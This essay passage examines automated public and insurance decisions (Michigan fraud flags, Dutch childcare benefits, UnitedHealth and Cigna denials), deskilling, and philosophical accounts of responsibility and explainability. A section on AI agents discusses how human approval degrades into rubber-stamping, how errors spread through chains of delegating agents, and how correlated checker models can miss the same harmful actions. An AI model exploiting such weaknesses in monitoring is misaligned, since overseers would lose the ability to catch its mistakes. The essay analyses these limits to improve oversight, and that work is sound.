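People accused of fraud also had trouble checking the system from outside. Michigan's state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given them proper notice, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). When people did appeal, the fraud finding was upheld only 8 per cent of the time. In autumn 2015 the agency said that employees would start checking the findings, according to FOX 17's *New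 state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

The lawsuit over the seized money took more than eight years. A court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024 for a class of about 3,000 people, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). That is about $6,700 each before lawyers' fees. The computer accused about 40,000 people, according to a press report held by the AI Incident Database. Most of them got nothing from this settlement, because it covered only people whose wages or other assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015.

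### The Dutch childcare benefits

In 2013, the Dutch tax office, which paid parents part of the cost of childcare, began using a model to give applications a risk score. Staff manually checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these staff were not told why an application had scored highly, so they had to demand papers from the parents to find out what might be wrong.

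An applicant's score depended partly on whether they had Dutch nationality. A foreign parent could therefore face more checks than a Dutch parent with identical paperwork. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the office €2.75 million. Any office that checks some people more closely will find more missing receipts among them, and if it learns from those results, its suspicion will appear justified.

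If parents could not show that they had paid their full share of the childcare bill, even because of one missing receipt, the tax office read the law as requiring them to repay the entire year's benefit. A hypothetical family that received €10,000 and could not account for €100 of its own contribution would owe the full €10,000. In its 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the parliamentary committee that investigated the affair blamed ministers, parliament, officials and judges. The country's highest administrative court had upheld this reading of the law for years and did not reverse its position until October 2019.

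Replacing the model with a random draw would have spread the checks more fairly, but the families selected would still have faced ruin over small gaps. The model also did not select all the affected families. Fraud investigators stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a particular childcare agency, though they had no evidence against most of the parents. The reviewing official lacked information about the score, and under the all-or-nothing rule she could not ask for only €100 back.

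The government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and promised each victim at least €30,000. The authorities have since recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims, and compensating them has taken years.

### Doctors who sign for insurers

The American insurance cases are less settled, because much of the evidence comes from lawsuits and journalists, and the companies dispute it. In both cases, a doctor or another employee formally makes the decision.

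nH Predict is a tool that estimates how many days of care an older patient will need in a nursing home after leaving hospital, by comparing her with past patients. A UnitedHealth subsidiary used it for Medicare Advantage, the private version of America's public insurance for older people. In a 2023 investigation for the medical news site STAT, Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported that managers had set a target for employees to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the days predicted. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that leaves less than five hours. A case manager who thinks that a patient still can't climb her own stairs would miss the target by giving her one more day.

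Families of patients sued in the same year, in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. They allege that the company used the tool in place of doctors' judgement and cut off care that patients needed. They also allege that more than 90 per cent of appeals succeeded, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and says it is a guide for planning care. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed, partly because the policy documents had described decisions as being made by clinical staff and doctors. He did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

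By the plaintiffs' own figures, 20 people would appeal out of every 10,000 denials, and 18 or more would win. Those 20 probably had unusually strong cases or unusually determined relatives, so their success is weak evidence about the other 9,980 and doesn't support the common description of the 90 per cent as the tool's error rate. The figures do suggest that the company would have learned very little from appeals about how often it was wrong.

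*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a US Senate subcommittee report, found that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9 per cent of requests for care after hospital in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. Automation grew over the same period, but these figures don't show how much of the increase in denials it caused.

In a 2023 ProPublica investigation, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong described a simpler system called PXDX, which compares a patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that the insurer accepts for it. Using internal records, they found that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The doctors signed denials in batches, and a former Cigna doctor told the reporters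 that it took ten seconds to do fifty.

Cigna disputed the account. It said that the system was simple sorting technology, not AI, that it applied mostly to inexpensive tests, and that nobody went without care because the review came after treatment. Even if that is true, patients still received unexpected bills. In 2025, a federal court in California let part of a lawsuit over the system go ahead.

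Nobody could exercise medical judgement in 1.2 seconds, so the signature must have served another purpose. Many states require a doctor to review a denial on medical grounds, and a signature lets an insurer say that one did. The list may have been sensible, but if the reporting is right, the fault lay in a policy of treating a mismatch with it as a doctor's conclusion about a patient.

### Bainbridge's irony

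Institutions often respond to such failures by promising that a trained person will step in on difficult cases. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this promise is hard to keep. She was writing about chemical plants, steelworks and aircraft, where engineers had automated the routine work and left an operator to watch the dials.

Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. She takes over when something goes wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. But she developed her skill by running the plant by hand on ordinary days, which she no longer does. After years of monitoring, even an experienced operator may therefore have lost that skill. Bainbridge also cited vigilance research which found that even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display where very little happens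 for more than about half an hour.

She noticed that the problem is hard to see with the first generation of operators. The operators of her day had learned on manual plants, so they could still take over, and managers could reasonably conclude that the arrangement worked. Their successors would never have had the same practice. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because they give people the fewest chances to learn on the job. Managers who bought such a system to save money are unlikely to welcome the extra expense.

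The argument also applies to judgement, for example in benefit appeals. Suppose a referee hears 500 appeals a year, of which 450 are routine. From the routine ones she learns what an ordinary employer's story sounds like, how people describe a sick child, and which documents usually turn up. If software takes over those 450, she has more time for the 50 hard appeals but fewer ordinary ones to compare them with. After a few years she may be slower to notice that an employer's account is odd, and a new referee who starts with only the hard appeals may never learn to notice it.

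*Deskilling* is the loss of a professional ability through lack of practice after a system takes over the task. It is a problem when someone still needs the ability. Few people regret that bank clerks no longer add long columns of figures by hand, and a clerk can check a calculator with another calculator. But a referee who supervises drafts needs to be able to judge an appeal herself, because otherwise she has nothing to compare a draft with and is less likely to catch a wrong one.

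### Polyps in Poland

Until recently, most evidence of deskilling came from pilots and factory operators. The best-known study of deskilling in doctors who use AI is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for growths called adenomas, some of which would later turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

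Four Polish centres introduced such a tool at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. Afterwards, doctors used it in some examinations and not in others, depending on the date. The researchers could therefore compare the doctors' performance without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after.

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
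| Without AI, after the tool arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after the tool arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In every 1,000 colonoscopies done without AI, doctors would therefore miss adenomas in about 60 patients whom they would previously have identified. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a lack of basic training can't explain it.

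However, something else may have changed at the same time. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the three months after the tool arrived, up from 795 in the three months before, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. The patients may also have differed in ways the records did not capture. The last row of the table gives some support to this objection. Randomised trials have generally found that such tools raise detection, yet these doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Either their own performance had dropped too far for the tool to make up for it, or something unrelated to the tool had lowered all the rates.

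The study also can't distinguish lost skill from lost effort. A doctor used to having the tool mark the screen might still recognise an adenoma as well as before but search less actively when it is off. Three months is a short time to forget something practised 2,000 times, so a change of habit seems at least as likely. The result for the patient is the same, but the remedies differ, because a habit might return after a week without the tool, while a lost skill would need retraining. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the tool, then compare both groups without it.

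If the effect is real, it complicates decisions about whether to buy the tool. A hospital that compared examinations with and without AI only after introducing the tool would see detection rates of 25.3 per cent with AI and 22.4 per cent without, and conclude that AI helps. It would miss that doctors' detection rate was higher than both figures before the tool was introduced.

### When there is no way back

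An institution becomes dependent on a system when it can no longer do the task without it. This can happen because staff lose the skill, but it can also happen because the volume of work grows too large to do by hand, as it did with Robodebt. The government planned some 867,000 reviews for the first three financial years it examined, which would have taken more than 43 years at the old pace of 20,000 a year. It had also counted on the package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, so an official who proposed returning to manual checks would have been proposing a budget shortfall. When the online system failed, the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff just to handle enquiries, and the government never made the promised savings.

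An institution may also lose the independent decisions it could use to check the system. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe a loop in which language models learn from records of human behaviour that earlier models have already shaped. They argue that filtering out machine-written text would not solve this, because people's own choices have changed. They present this as a risk to investigate across society as a whole, but a single office could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Nevada's tool compares each new appeal with earlier ones. After ten years, most of those earlier rulings would be drafts that the tool had written and a referee had signed, so its agreement with past rulings would mostly show that it was consistent with its own earlier drafts.

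### Agents that ask permission

By 2026 many organisations were using software agents, some of which need a person's approval before certain steps. An agent that handles benefit files might need approval to open a medical record, email an employer or change a payment. Suppose it sends 100 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to read properly. One agent takes up 50 minutes of a supervisor's day, and ten take up more than eight hours. A supervisor with other work will start approving requests unread or let the agents proceed without approval.

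*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports a similar pattern among users of the company's coding agent. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving actions beforehand to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. That can be a reasonable way to supervise programming, because a programmer can usually undo a bad change, but someone supervising benefit payments may not notice a mistake until a family has missed its rent.

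Managers of people face a similar limit. Organisation theorists use the term *span of control* for the number of workers one manager can manage effectively. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply the idea to AI agents and ask how many one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. They give no general number, because it depends on the task and on how serious a mistake would be. For example, a supervisor might manage fifty agents that file documents but only two that stop payments.

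Agents can also pass parts of their work to other agents, so the person who gave the original instruction may never see most of the later ones. Suppose the referee asks an agent to prepare the warehouse worker's appeal. The first agent tells a second to collect the evidence about her absences, and the second tells a third to fetch her attendance records. The hospital's letter isn't an attendance record, so it never reaches the draft, even though no agent disobeyed an instruction or did anything a safety filter would stop.

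Tomašev and colleagues explain such failures with another idea from the study of organisations, the *zone of indifference*, which is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. They argue that current systems will comply with nearly anything that doesn't trigger a hard violation, so small misunderstandings can spread quickly down a long chain. If, for illustration, each handover preserves the referee's meaning 95 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent, five handovers preserve it only 77 per cent of the time. They propose building agents that notice when a permitted request is ambiguous in context, and then question it or ask a person to verify it. That might have saved the hospital letter, but it would also send more questions to a supervisor who already has too many.

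Organisations can give some of the checking to another system, which doesn't get tired and can read every request. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, 50 of them harmful, and a checking model catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones. Five get through each day. A second checker with the same success rate would reduce that to about one every two days if the two checkers' mistakes were independent. If both came from the same developer and learned from similar data, they might miss the same five, and the second would reassure people without catching any more harmful actions. In the warehouse worker's case, a checker that received only the draft and the attendance records would find that they agreed.

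## Who is responsible, on Coeckelbergh's account?

If the referee signs a draft that leaves out the hospital's letter and the warehouse worker loses her benefit, she might reasonably ask who is responsible. The software wrote the ruling, but it can't apologise or pay her rent. The referee had only ten minutes to read it, and the software's developers have never heard of her.

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, asks who is responsible for a decision like this and to whom they are responsible. He argues that the second question matters at least as much as the first, because the worker can demand reasons from whoever decided against her. Discussions of AI usually concentrate on the first question.

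### Why it has to be a person

Coeckelbergh starts from the assumption that only humans can be responsible. He doesn't try to prove this assumption, and he leaves open whether it reflects a fact about machines or only a social convention. He accepts that an AI system can act, in that it does things with moral consequences. But he thinks it lacks freedom and consciousness, so it makes no sense to demand that it act voluntarily or know what it is doing. The law already treats other non-human things similarly. A company, for example, can be a legal person, but its responsibility leads back to humans.

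Some philosophers would instead spread responsibility across a network of people and machines, a view Coeckelbergh mentions but sets aside. The choice between the two views makes little difference in the worker's case, because blaming the drafting tool for its share would not get her an answer or her money.

If machines can't be responsible, we have to look for responsibility among the people who built, bought and used the system. Coeckelbergh acknowledges that there may not always be a responsible person, and cites Andreas Matthias's term for this, a *responsibility gap*.

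Philosophers since Aristotle have usually set two conditions for holding someone responsible. The *control condition* is that the act started with that person and that they had enough control over it. The *epistemic condition* is that they knew what they were doing. A clerk fails the control condition if she stops a payment because her computer freezes halfway through a correction. She fails the epistemic condition if she stops it because a colleague has put another claimant's letter in the file, unless she should have noticed the wrong name.

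### Speed, many hands and "many things"

Automation can weaken human control simply by being fast. A missile-defence system may have to fire before anyone could decide whether it should, and trading software buys and sells faster than a trader can follow. In such cases, a person on the loop has no real control, because the chance to intervene passes before she understands what is happening.

Insurers and benefits offices seldom have to make decisions within seconds. Cigna doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each denial, but nothing about the task required that pace, so whoever organised the work that way had a good deal of control over the result.

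It is also hard to tell who had control when many people contributed to an outcome, which philosophers call the *problem of many hands*. Coeckelbergh's example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Those who might be responsible include the software developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber, the person in the car, the pedestrian and the state that regulated the tests. One response is that they all share the responsibility. Coeckelbergh agrees, but this doesn't settle how large each share is, and people have an interest in understating their own. In the Robodebt affair, for example, officials misled the Ombudsman's office about the legal advice they had received.

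In the worker's case, the shares might look like this:

| Person | What they controlled | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Referee | Whether to sign the draft | What the draft said, but not that a letter was missing |
| Manager | How many minutes each review could take | That reviews were short, but nothing about this worker |
| Developer | How the tool gathered documents | That it sometimes missed one, but not in which cases |
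| Official who bought the tool | Whether to buy it, and how accurate it had to be | That the contract allowed one wrong draft in ten |

Everyone in the table had some control and some knowledge, but nobody knowingly let through a draft that omitted a letter. The manager still seems more responsible than the referee if he set the target knowing that ten minutes was too short to read a file. Coeckelbergh gives no formula for such comparisons, but his two conditions suggest comparing how much control and knowledge each person had.

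The contributions also happen at different times. Some people collect the data behind an AI system, and others sell or process it. Software built for one purpose may later be used for another, as when the police use medical face-recognition software for surveillance. Nobody can reconstruct this history unless someone recorded who did what and when. A Royal Commission with legal powers was able to reconstruct it for Robodebt, which a claimant who had lost one appeal could not have done.

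Coeckelbergh adds "many things" to the many hands, meaning the different pieces of technology that contribute to an outcome. For instance, reports after the crash of Lion Air flight 610 suggested that a sensor had malfunctioned. In the worker's case, the hospital may have sent a paper letter that a scanner failed to read. The AI would then have drafted a sensible ruling from the documents it had, and an engineer who looked only for faults in the model would find none.

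Some causes have no identifiable author. A model that learns from text on the web may reproduce a gender bias that built up over centuries of English usage. Coeckelbergh thinks that responsibility in such a case is limited and has a tragic side, but that the people who use the model can still correct for some of the bias.

This complexity also gives people a convenient excuse. In *Ethics of AI*, a review of Coeckelbergh's later book *AI Ethics*, which restates the argument, Santoni de Sio (2021) asks whether we face a "digital Nuremberg" in which professionals avoid accountability by pointing to the system around them. He would have liked the book to refer more explicitly to the problem of many hands and the responsibility gap, both of which the 2019 article discusses by name.

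### Deciding with an instrument one doesn't understand

Aristotle listed several things a person may not know when acting, including what she is doing, to whom, and with what instrument. Coeckelbergh observes that later philosophers have often ignored the instrument. The instrument matters for machine learning because even a model's developers may know how it works in general without knowing how it reached a result about one person. Older programs often followed a decision tree written by experts, so anyone with access to the code could trace the steps.

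One of Coeckelbergh's examples is a judge who relies on a reoffending score without knowing how the system arrived at it. She knows she is lengthening a prison term, but in a sense she doesn't know what she is doing. If most of a defendant's score came from his postcode, she would be punishing him for living in a poor district without knowing it. Coeckelbergh calls such reliance morally problematic and suggests it may even be a blameworthy attempt to offload responsibility. But blaming her would leave her just as ignorant, so he also asks how education and organisations could help people like her learn what they need to know.

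One might object that doctors prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how the drugs work, and we still think the doctors know what they are doing. A doctor needs to know how often a drug helps, for which patients and at what risk. Perhaps a judge needs to know only the same things about a score.

The objection has some merit, and Coeckelbergh asks only that users know their instrument well enough. But the factors behind a score are, in effect, the judge's reasons for treating this man more harshly, while a drug's chemistry is not the doctor's reason for treating the patient. If the law forbids her to consider one of those factors, the score's accuracy doesn't make that factor a permissible reason.

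### What the judge owes the defendant

Control and knowledge both concern the person who decides. Coeckelbergh also considers the person affected by the decision, whom he calls the *responsibility patient*, using "patient" in the old sense of someone who is acted upon. The responsible agent owes this person reasons for the decision, and responsibility in this sense is called *answerability*.

The judge who can't explain the score therefore doesn't know enough about what she is doing, and she can't answer the defendant when he rightly asks why she decided as she did. The same is true of a banker who refuses credit because the software recommended it and can't tell the applicant the reason. These two failures can also occur separately. A judge who understood the score but refused to discuss it would satisfy the epistemic condition and still fail the defendant. This is why Coeckelbergh treats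 answerability as an additional justification for explainable AI, and possibly the main one.

On this view, people need to be able to explain the human decision, and a technical explanation of the system is useful only if it helps them do so. In the invented example, the bank refused anyone whose chance of default was above 10 per cent, because it counted its own losses and left out the applicant's. Software could list every factor behind one applicant's score of 12 per cent without mentioning that choice. The bank refused her partly because of her score and partly because of someone's view about whose losses matter, and only a person at the bank can defend that view to her.

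The argument also favours some tools over others. A judge who uses the Public Safety Assessment can tell Daniel that his pending charge added three points to his new-arrest total. She probably can't explain why it added three points rather than two, though the developers could. With a proprietary tool such as COMPAS, she would struggle to tell him even how much the charge added.

Coeckelbergh thinks people can give such answers if and only if two conditions hold. The system must be transparent enough for one human to explain the decision to another, which is much less than complete transparency. The people answering must also be willing, able and educated enough to imagine what affected people may want to know. He recommends asking the affected people directly.

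Software cannot meet the second condition for an official. A referee may have the right page of the transcript in front of her and still tell the worker only that she "did not satisfy the notification requirement", when the worker wants to know whether anyone took her son's illness into account.

A good answer doesn't have to include everything that contributed to the decision. People seldom give each other complete causal histories, and the worker might learn less from a long one than from two relevant sentences. Someone has to choose those sentences, which is another reason Coeckelbergh wants humans to do the explaining.

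### The people who get nothing

Coeckelbergh acknowledges that most of his examples come from cars and aircraft, but he intends the argument to cover every use of AI. After a crash it is usually clear who has been harmed, and their families ask what happened. Allocation is harder because a decision to help one person also affects those who miss out. Coeckelbergh doesn't discuss those people, but his reasoning seems to cover them, since losing a place can matter as much to one person as getting it does to another.

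Suppose a woman's score falls just short of the cut-off in the city that can help only 50 of its tenants at risk of eviction. A caseworker could explain her score by pointing to her arrears and income, but that would not answer her question of why another tenant got the help instead. A full answer would have to mention the other tenants' scores, the size of the budget, and the council's decision to rank people by risk rather than by how much a caseworker could do for them. The caseworker can't show her the other tenants' files and didn't set the budget. Several people therefore owe her parts of the answer, and the council owes her the largest part because it chose the rule.

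People who miss out may not know there is anything to ask about. For example, the patients whose illnesses the American hospital software underestimated may never have heard of the care programme. Coeckelbergh allows others to demand an explanation on behalf of people who cannot, and Obermeyer and colleagues in effect did this when they compared the software's scores with the patients' health.

Coeckelbergh also asks whether people need explanations or reasons, and says much the same holds for both. The liver scheme suggests that the two can differ. A doctor could tell the 30-year-old who was passed over for a liver in favour of a 65-year-old that the score counts only five years of survival. If she asked why it stops at five and the doctor could only repeat the rule, he would have explained the calculation without giving her a reason to accept it.

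### When the question comes too late

Coeckelbergh doubts whether society should allow some kinds of automation at all. In military defence and high-frequency trading, systems can make so many decisions so quickly that the harm is done before anyone can ask why, so better explanations would not help.

A welfare office can usually correct a decision afterwards, so speed alone is less serious there, but volume can have a similar effect. Robodebt sent 20,000 letters a week. Speaking to every recipient for ten minutes would have taken about 3,300 staff hours a week, the work of roughly 90 full-time employees.

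His doubt suggests that an institution should not make more decisions than its staff can answer for, though he doesn't state this limit himself. A welfare office could still freely automate the payments people expect, since few ask why they received them, and keep its staff for refusals and debts.

### Distance from the people on the screen

Coeckelbergh's earlier paper *Drones, information technology, and distance* (2013) considers how technology changes what a decision-maker can see of the person affected. A drone pilot can kill someone thousands of miles away who appears to her as a shape on a screen. The technology bridges the physical distance but creates *moral distance*, because the target no longer seems a vulnerable person like herself. Coeckelbergh connects this with the epistemic condition, since a pilot who doesn't see what a missile does to people doesn't fully know what she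 is doing.

He then qualifies the claim. Drone crews spend most of their time on surveillance, and their cameras show individuals. One American colonel described watching parents with their children, and boys and girls playing football. Crews may start to imagine these people's lives and feel for them, which Coeckelbergh calls "empathic bridging". He doesn't claim that this generally stops them from killing.

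The qualification matters for offices too, because it means a screen doesn't have to create moral distance. A referee who hears the worker on Zoom is physically remote but has listened to her talk about her son, while a colleague who clears the backlog from the next room sees only a case number and a draft.

However, the article assumes that feeling and imagination are central to morality. Someone who worries that sympathetic defendants get better treatment might see some distance as a safeguard. The same disagreement arises over the war-crimes appeal experiment, in which the defendant's character swayed human judges but not GPT-4o.

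Coeckelbergh (2015) argues in *Money Machines* that electronic trading and payment systems make relations between people more impersonal, so it becomes harder to act responsibly and to say who is responsible. He denies that this is inevitable, because people still run the markets and could use the technology differently.

*The tragedy of the master* (2015) examines what delegation does to the people who delegate. Coeckelbergh argues that the main problem is that we remain the robots' masters, not that they will enslave us, as popular warnings predict. He draws on Hegel's account of a master who lives off a slave's work, comes to depend on him and loses touch with the things the slave makes. In the same way, automation threatens to leave us vulnerable, alienated and eventually automated ourselves. The paper's definition of work excludes only monitoring a machine but includes repairing it,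 which involves practical know-how. A referee who rewrites a bad draft is closer to the repairer than one who signs a good draft.

Coeckelbergh himself criticises this framing. He questions the language of masters and slaves and objects to what it assumes about people's relations with technology, though he thinks it usefully draws attention to relations between people, such as power and unemployment. His criticism seems right for a benefits office. The agency may well come to depend on its tool, but the person who goes without money is the claimant, who was never anyone's master.

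### Starting from the person who asks

Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020), in *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, want a more radical change in the concept of responsibility. They divide the traditional concept into five parts, using the example of a thief who must answer to a judge for stealing a book. In the worker's appeal, the referee is responsible for the ruling. The authority the referee answers to is a court that could review it, and the standard is the state's unemployment law. The fifth part is the "addressee", the worker, who is the reason there is anything to answer for. They think philosophers underestimate this part most.

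The traditional concept identifies a responsible person by abilities such as communication, autonomy and judgement. If nobody with those abilities clearly fits, it identifies no one. One moderate repair is to hold "the system" responsible rather than any particular person. Coeckelbergh and Loh reject such repairs as inconsistent, because being able to answer is part of what "responsible" means.

They propose starting from the other person instead, drawing on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom another person's face makes a demand on me before I have reasoned about my duties. On this view, I am the one who is responsible. They also draw on Bruno Latour to suggest that we may be answerable to animals and even things, with humans speaking for them.

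The 2019 article adds the responsibility patient to the two traditional conditions, whereas the chapter starts with the patient. The chapter's approach would help the worker when she first contacts the agency, because the official who took her call could not dismiss her as another department's problem. It would help less after that, because even if everyone in the table of contributors told her "I am responsible", she would still need to know which of them could reopen her case. A temporary call-centre employee would also face demands about a policy they had no power to change.

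Coeckelbergh and Loh concede that the approach doesn't easily extend to collective or global problems, and say they are exploring it rather than defending it. The article's more conventional account is easier to use for an institution that has to assign duties.

### Opaque judges and recited reasons

Human reasons are often opaque too. If a simple decision tree can reproduce a judge's bail decisions from a few cues, a judge who says she weighed all the circumstances may be wrong about how she decided. It would be odd to demand a better explanation from a judge who uses a risk score than from one who doesn't.

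Coeckelbergh replies that we probably shouldn't ask more of people who use AI than of anyone else. This avoids a double standard, but if people's ordinary explanations of their decisions are often inaccurate, an explanation that is only as good may be of little use to the defendant.

Coeckelbergh could add, though he doesn't say so in the article, that a judge who gives a reason commits herself to it, even if she is mistaken about why she decided as she did. A higher court can reject the reason, and another defence lawyer can later ask why it doesn't apply to his client. If she says only that the risk score was high, she commits herself to very little.

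A reviewer who gives reasons that did not determine her decision is harder to deal with. Suppose a judge sees a high score, decides to jail a man, and then writes that he had a pending charge and had missed a hearing. Both facts are true and might justify the decision. But she would have released him on the same facts if the score had been low, so the answer he gets about why he was jailed is false. A tool that drafts the reasons along with the ruling makes it easier to give such an answer.

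Coeckelbergh's two conditions don't rule this out, because the system may be transparent enough and the judge able to explain herself. He could reply that her answer has to be honest, since the man asked why she jailed him, not whether the decision could be defended. That reply isn't in the article either, and it leaves a practical difficulty, because the judge may sincerely believe the reason she wrote down. A court could get some evidence by comparing decisions made with and without the score. If a missed hearing led to jail only when judges also saw a high score, the missed hearing would not be the whole reason.

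### Robbins's catch

Technology companies and public bodies had been adopting general principles that require AI to be explicable. Robbins (2019) argues against such principles in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*. He thinks the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. If his daughter hits her brother, he expects a reason, but if she suddenly starts dancing, he doesn't. Similarly, refusing a loan requires an explanation, but flagging a card payment as suspicious doesn't, because the customer can just confirm the payment.

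Coeckelbergh could accept most of this. He says that a lack of transparency may be fairly harmless when AI plays a board game, and he makes his main demand of the people who owe someone an answer. The two articles appeared in the same year, and neither is a reply to the other.

It can be hard to tell which uses are harmless, however. Robbins gives the example of software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. He says it can't cause harm, because a caller whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than if it had not been there. But when their aid failed to announce an event, Skitka's students missed it far more often than students without an aid did. Operators might likewise stop listening for what the software doesn't flag, a concern Robbins acknowledges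 in a footnote. The software may still be well worth using, because it probably saves more lives than are lost through reliance on it.

The two philosophers disagree more clearly about whom an explanation is for. Robbins thinks it is for the user, who needs it to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the output. An applicant who learns that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her can't tell whether it was high enough to justify a refusal, but a loan officer can.

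Coeckelbergh could reply, though he doesn't, that the applicant knows things the officer doesn't. For example, she may know that she paid off the debt in March. Robbins accepts that affected people should sometimes receive explanations for other purposes, such as contesting mistakes, so she might get one on either view. But on Robbins's view, the explanation would not help establish human control over the decision.

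The "catch" in his title is an argument against using machine learning for any decision that requires an explanation. A reviewer can use an explanation only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable. But if people know that, they could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

This treats a list of acceptable factors as a finished rule. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment could have guessed that missed hearings were relevant, but they needed past cases to work out how many points to add for one. People can also recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones beforehand. A loan officer would reject "the applicant is short" as a reason even if nobody had put height on a list of forbidden factors.

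Coeckelbergh doesn't make these replies, and Robbins still has a good point despite them. Once a court knows the weights, it can print them in a table and stop using the model that produced them.

### Whether the reviewer needs the system's reasons

Some philosophers ask for more than Coeckelbergh does. They argue that a reviewer often can't be morally responsible for a decision she makes with a system's advice unless she can access the system's reasons in a form she can compare with her own.

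Suppose a loan officer thinks, without being certain, that an applicant is a good risk because she has a steady job, but the system recommends refusal. The model may have picked up a real pattern, for example that the applicant's employer lays off staff every winter, or it may be penalising her for her postcode. If the officer can't tell which, she has no good way to choose between her own view and the system's. If she follows the advice and it was based on the postcode, she has treated the applicant unfairly without being in a position to know it. Opaque advice would therefore undermine the officer's responsibility in cases where she and the system disagree, which are the only ones where the advice makes much difference.

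To settle the disagreement, she would need to know which facts the system used, whether each counted for or against the applicant, and how heavily. She could then check whether the system used an incorrect fact or gave a correct one more weight than she would.

But if the system had proved right in 70 per cent of similar disagreements, the officer would have good reason to follow it without an explanation, as Meehl would have advised. To learn that figure, the bank would have to grant some loans against the system's advice, which it could do. Experiments have also found that explanations can make people more willing to accept advice whether or not it is correct. If explanations mattered only because they helped reviewers choose correctly, a bank whose system had a good track record might reasonably do without them.

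Coeckelbergh's argument from answerability gives the bank a different reason to provide explanations. An officer who defers to software with a good track record may well decide correctly. But when an applicant asks why the bank refused her, the officer can say only that the software is usually right. That is a reason for the officer to trust the software, but it doesn't explain why the bank refused her. It is a separate question whether she has a complaint if the refusal was correct.

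It may also be hard to find out why the system recommended refusing the applicant. Some techniques for explaining a complex model build a simpler one that gives similar results for similar cases, and then describe the simpler one. The officer could pass that description on to the applicant in good faith, and it might still be wrong about why she was refused.

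## Can delegation leave nobody responsible?

Each person who contributed to the warehouse worker's lost appeal had only a little control over it. Could enough delegation leave nobody responsible? Philosophers say there is a *responsibility gap* when someone ought to be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

If there is a responsibility gap, you could identify everyone who contributed to a harm and still find nobody responsible for it. This is different from not knowing whom to blame. If you step in chewing gum, somebody dropped it and shouldn't have, even though you will never find out who.

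### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary objects, where responsibility falls on whoever had control over what went wrong. If a candle burns down a house, we hold the person who lit it responsible if it was burning normally, but the manufacturer if it exploded, because nobody expects a candle to explode. A manual transfers control of a machine from its maker to its users by describing what the machine will do.

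He thinks machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. One of his examples is a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic where to wait. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale, as it was meant to. The mistake isn't a defect, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

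The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. Some machines change their own rules while they run, so neither the maker nor the user can predict or control what they do in a particular case.
3. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm these machines do.
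4. Society is unlikely to stop using them, so it faces a growing responsibility gap.

The argument also needs the machine itself not to be responsible, which few of Matthias's opponents dispute.

The argument doesn't apply to many of the systems that courts and welfare offices use. The Public Safety Assessment gives the same points to every defendant with the same record, and Robodebt used a formula whose errors the department had measured beforehand. Neither system changed its own rules, so the people behind them can't use that as an excuse. The argument applies better to a language model that drafts rulings, since nobody can tell in advance what it will write about a given appeal. But an agency can still test the model on old appeals and learn how often it makes mistakes.

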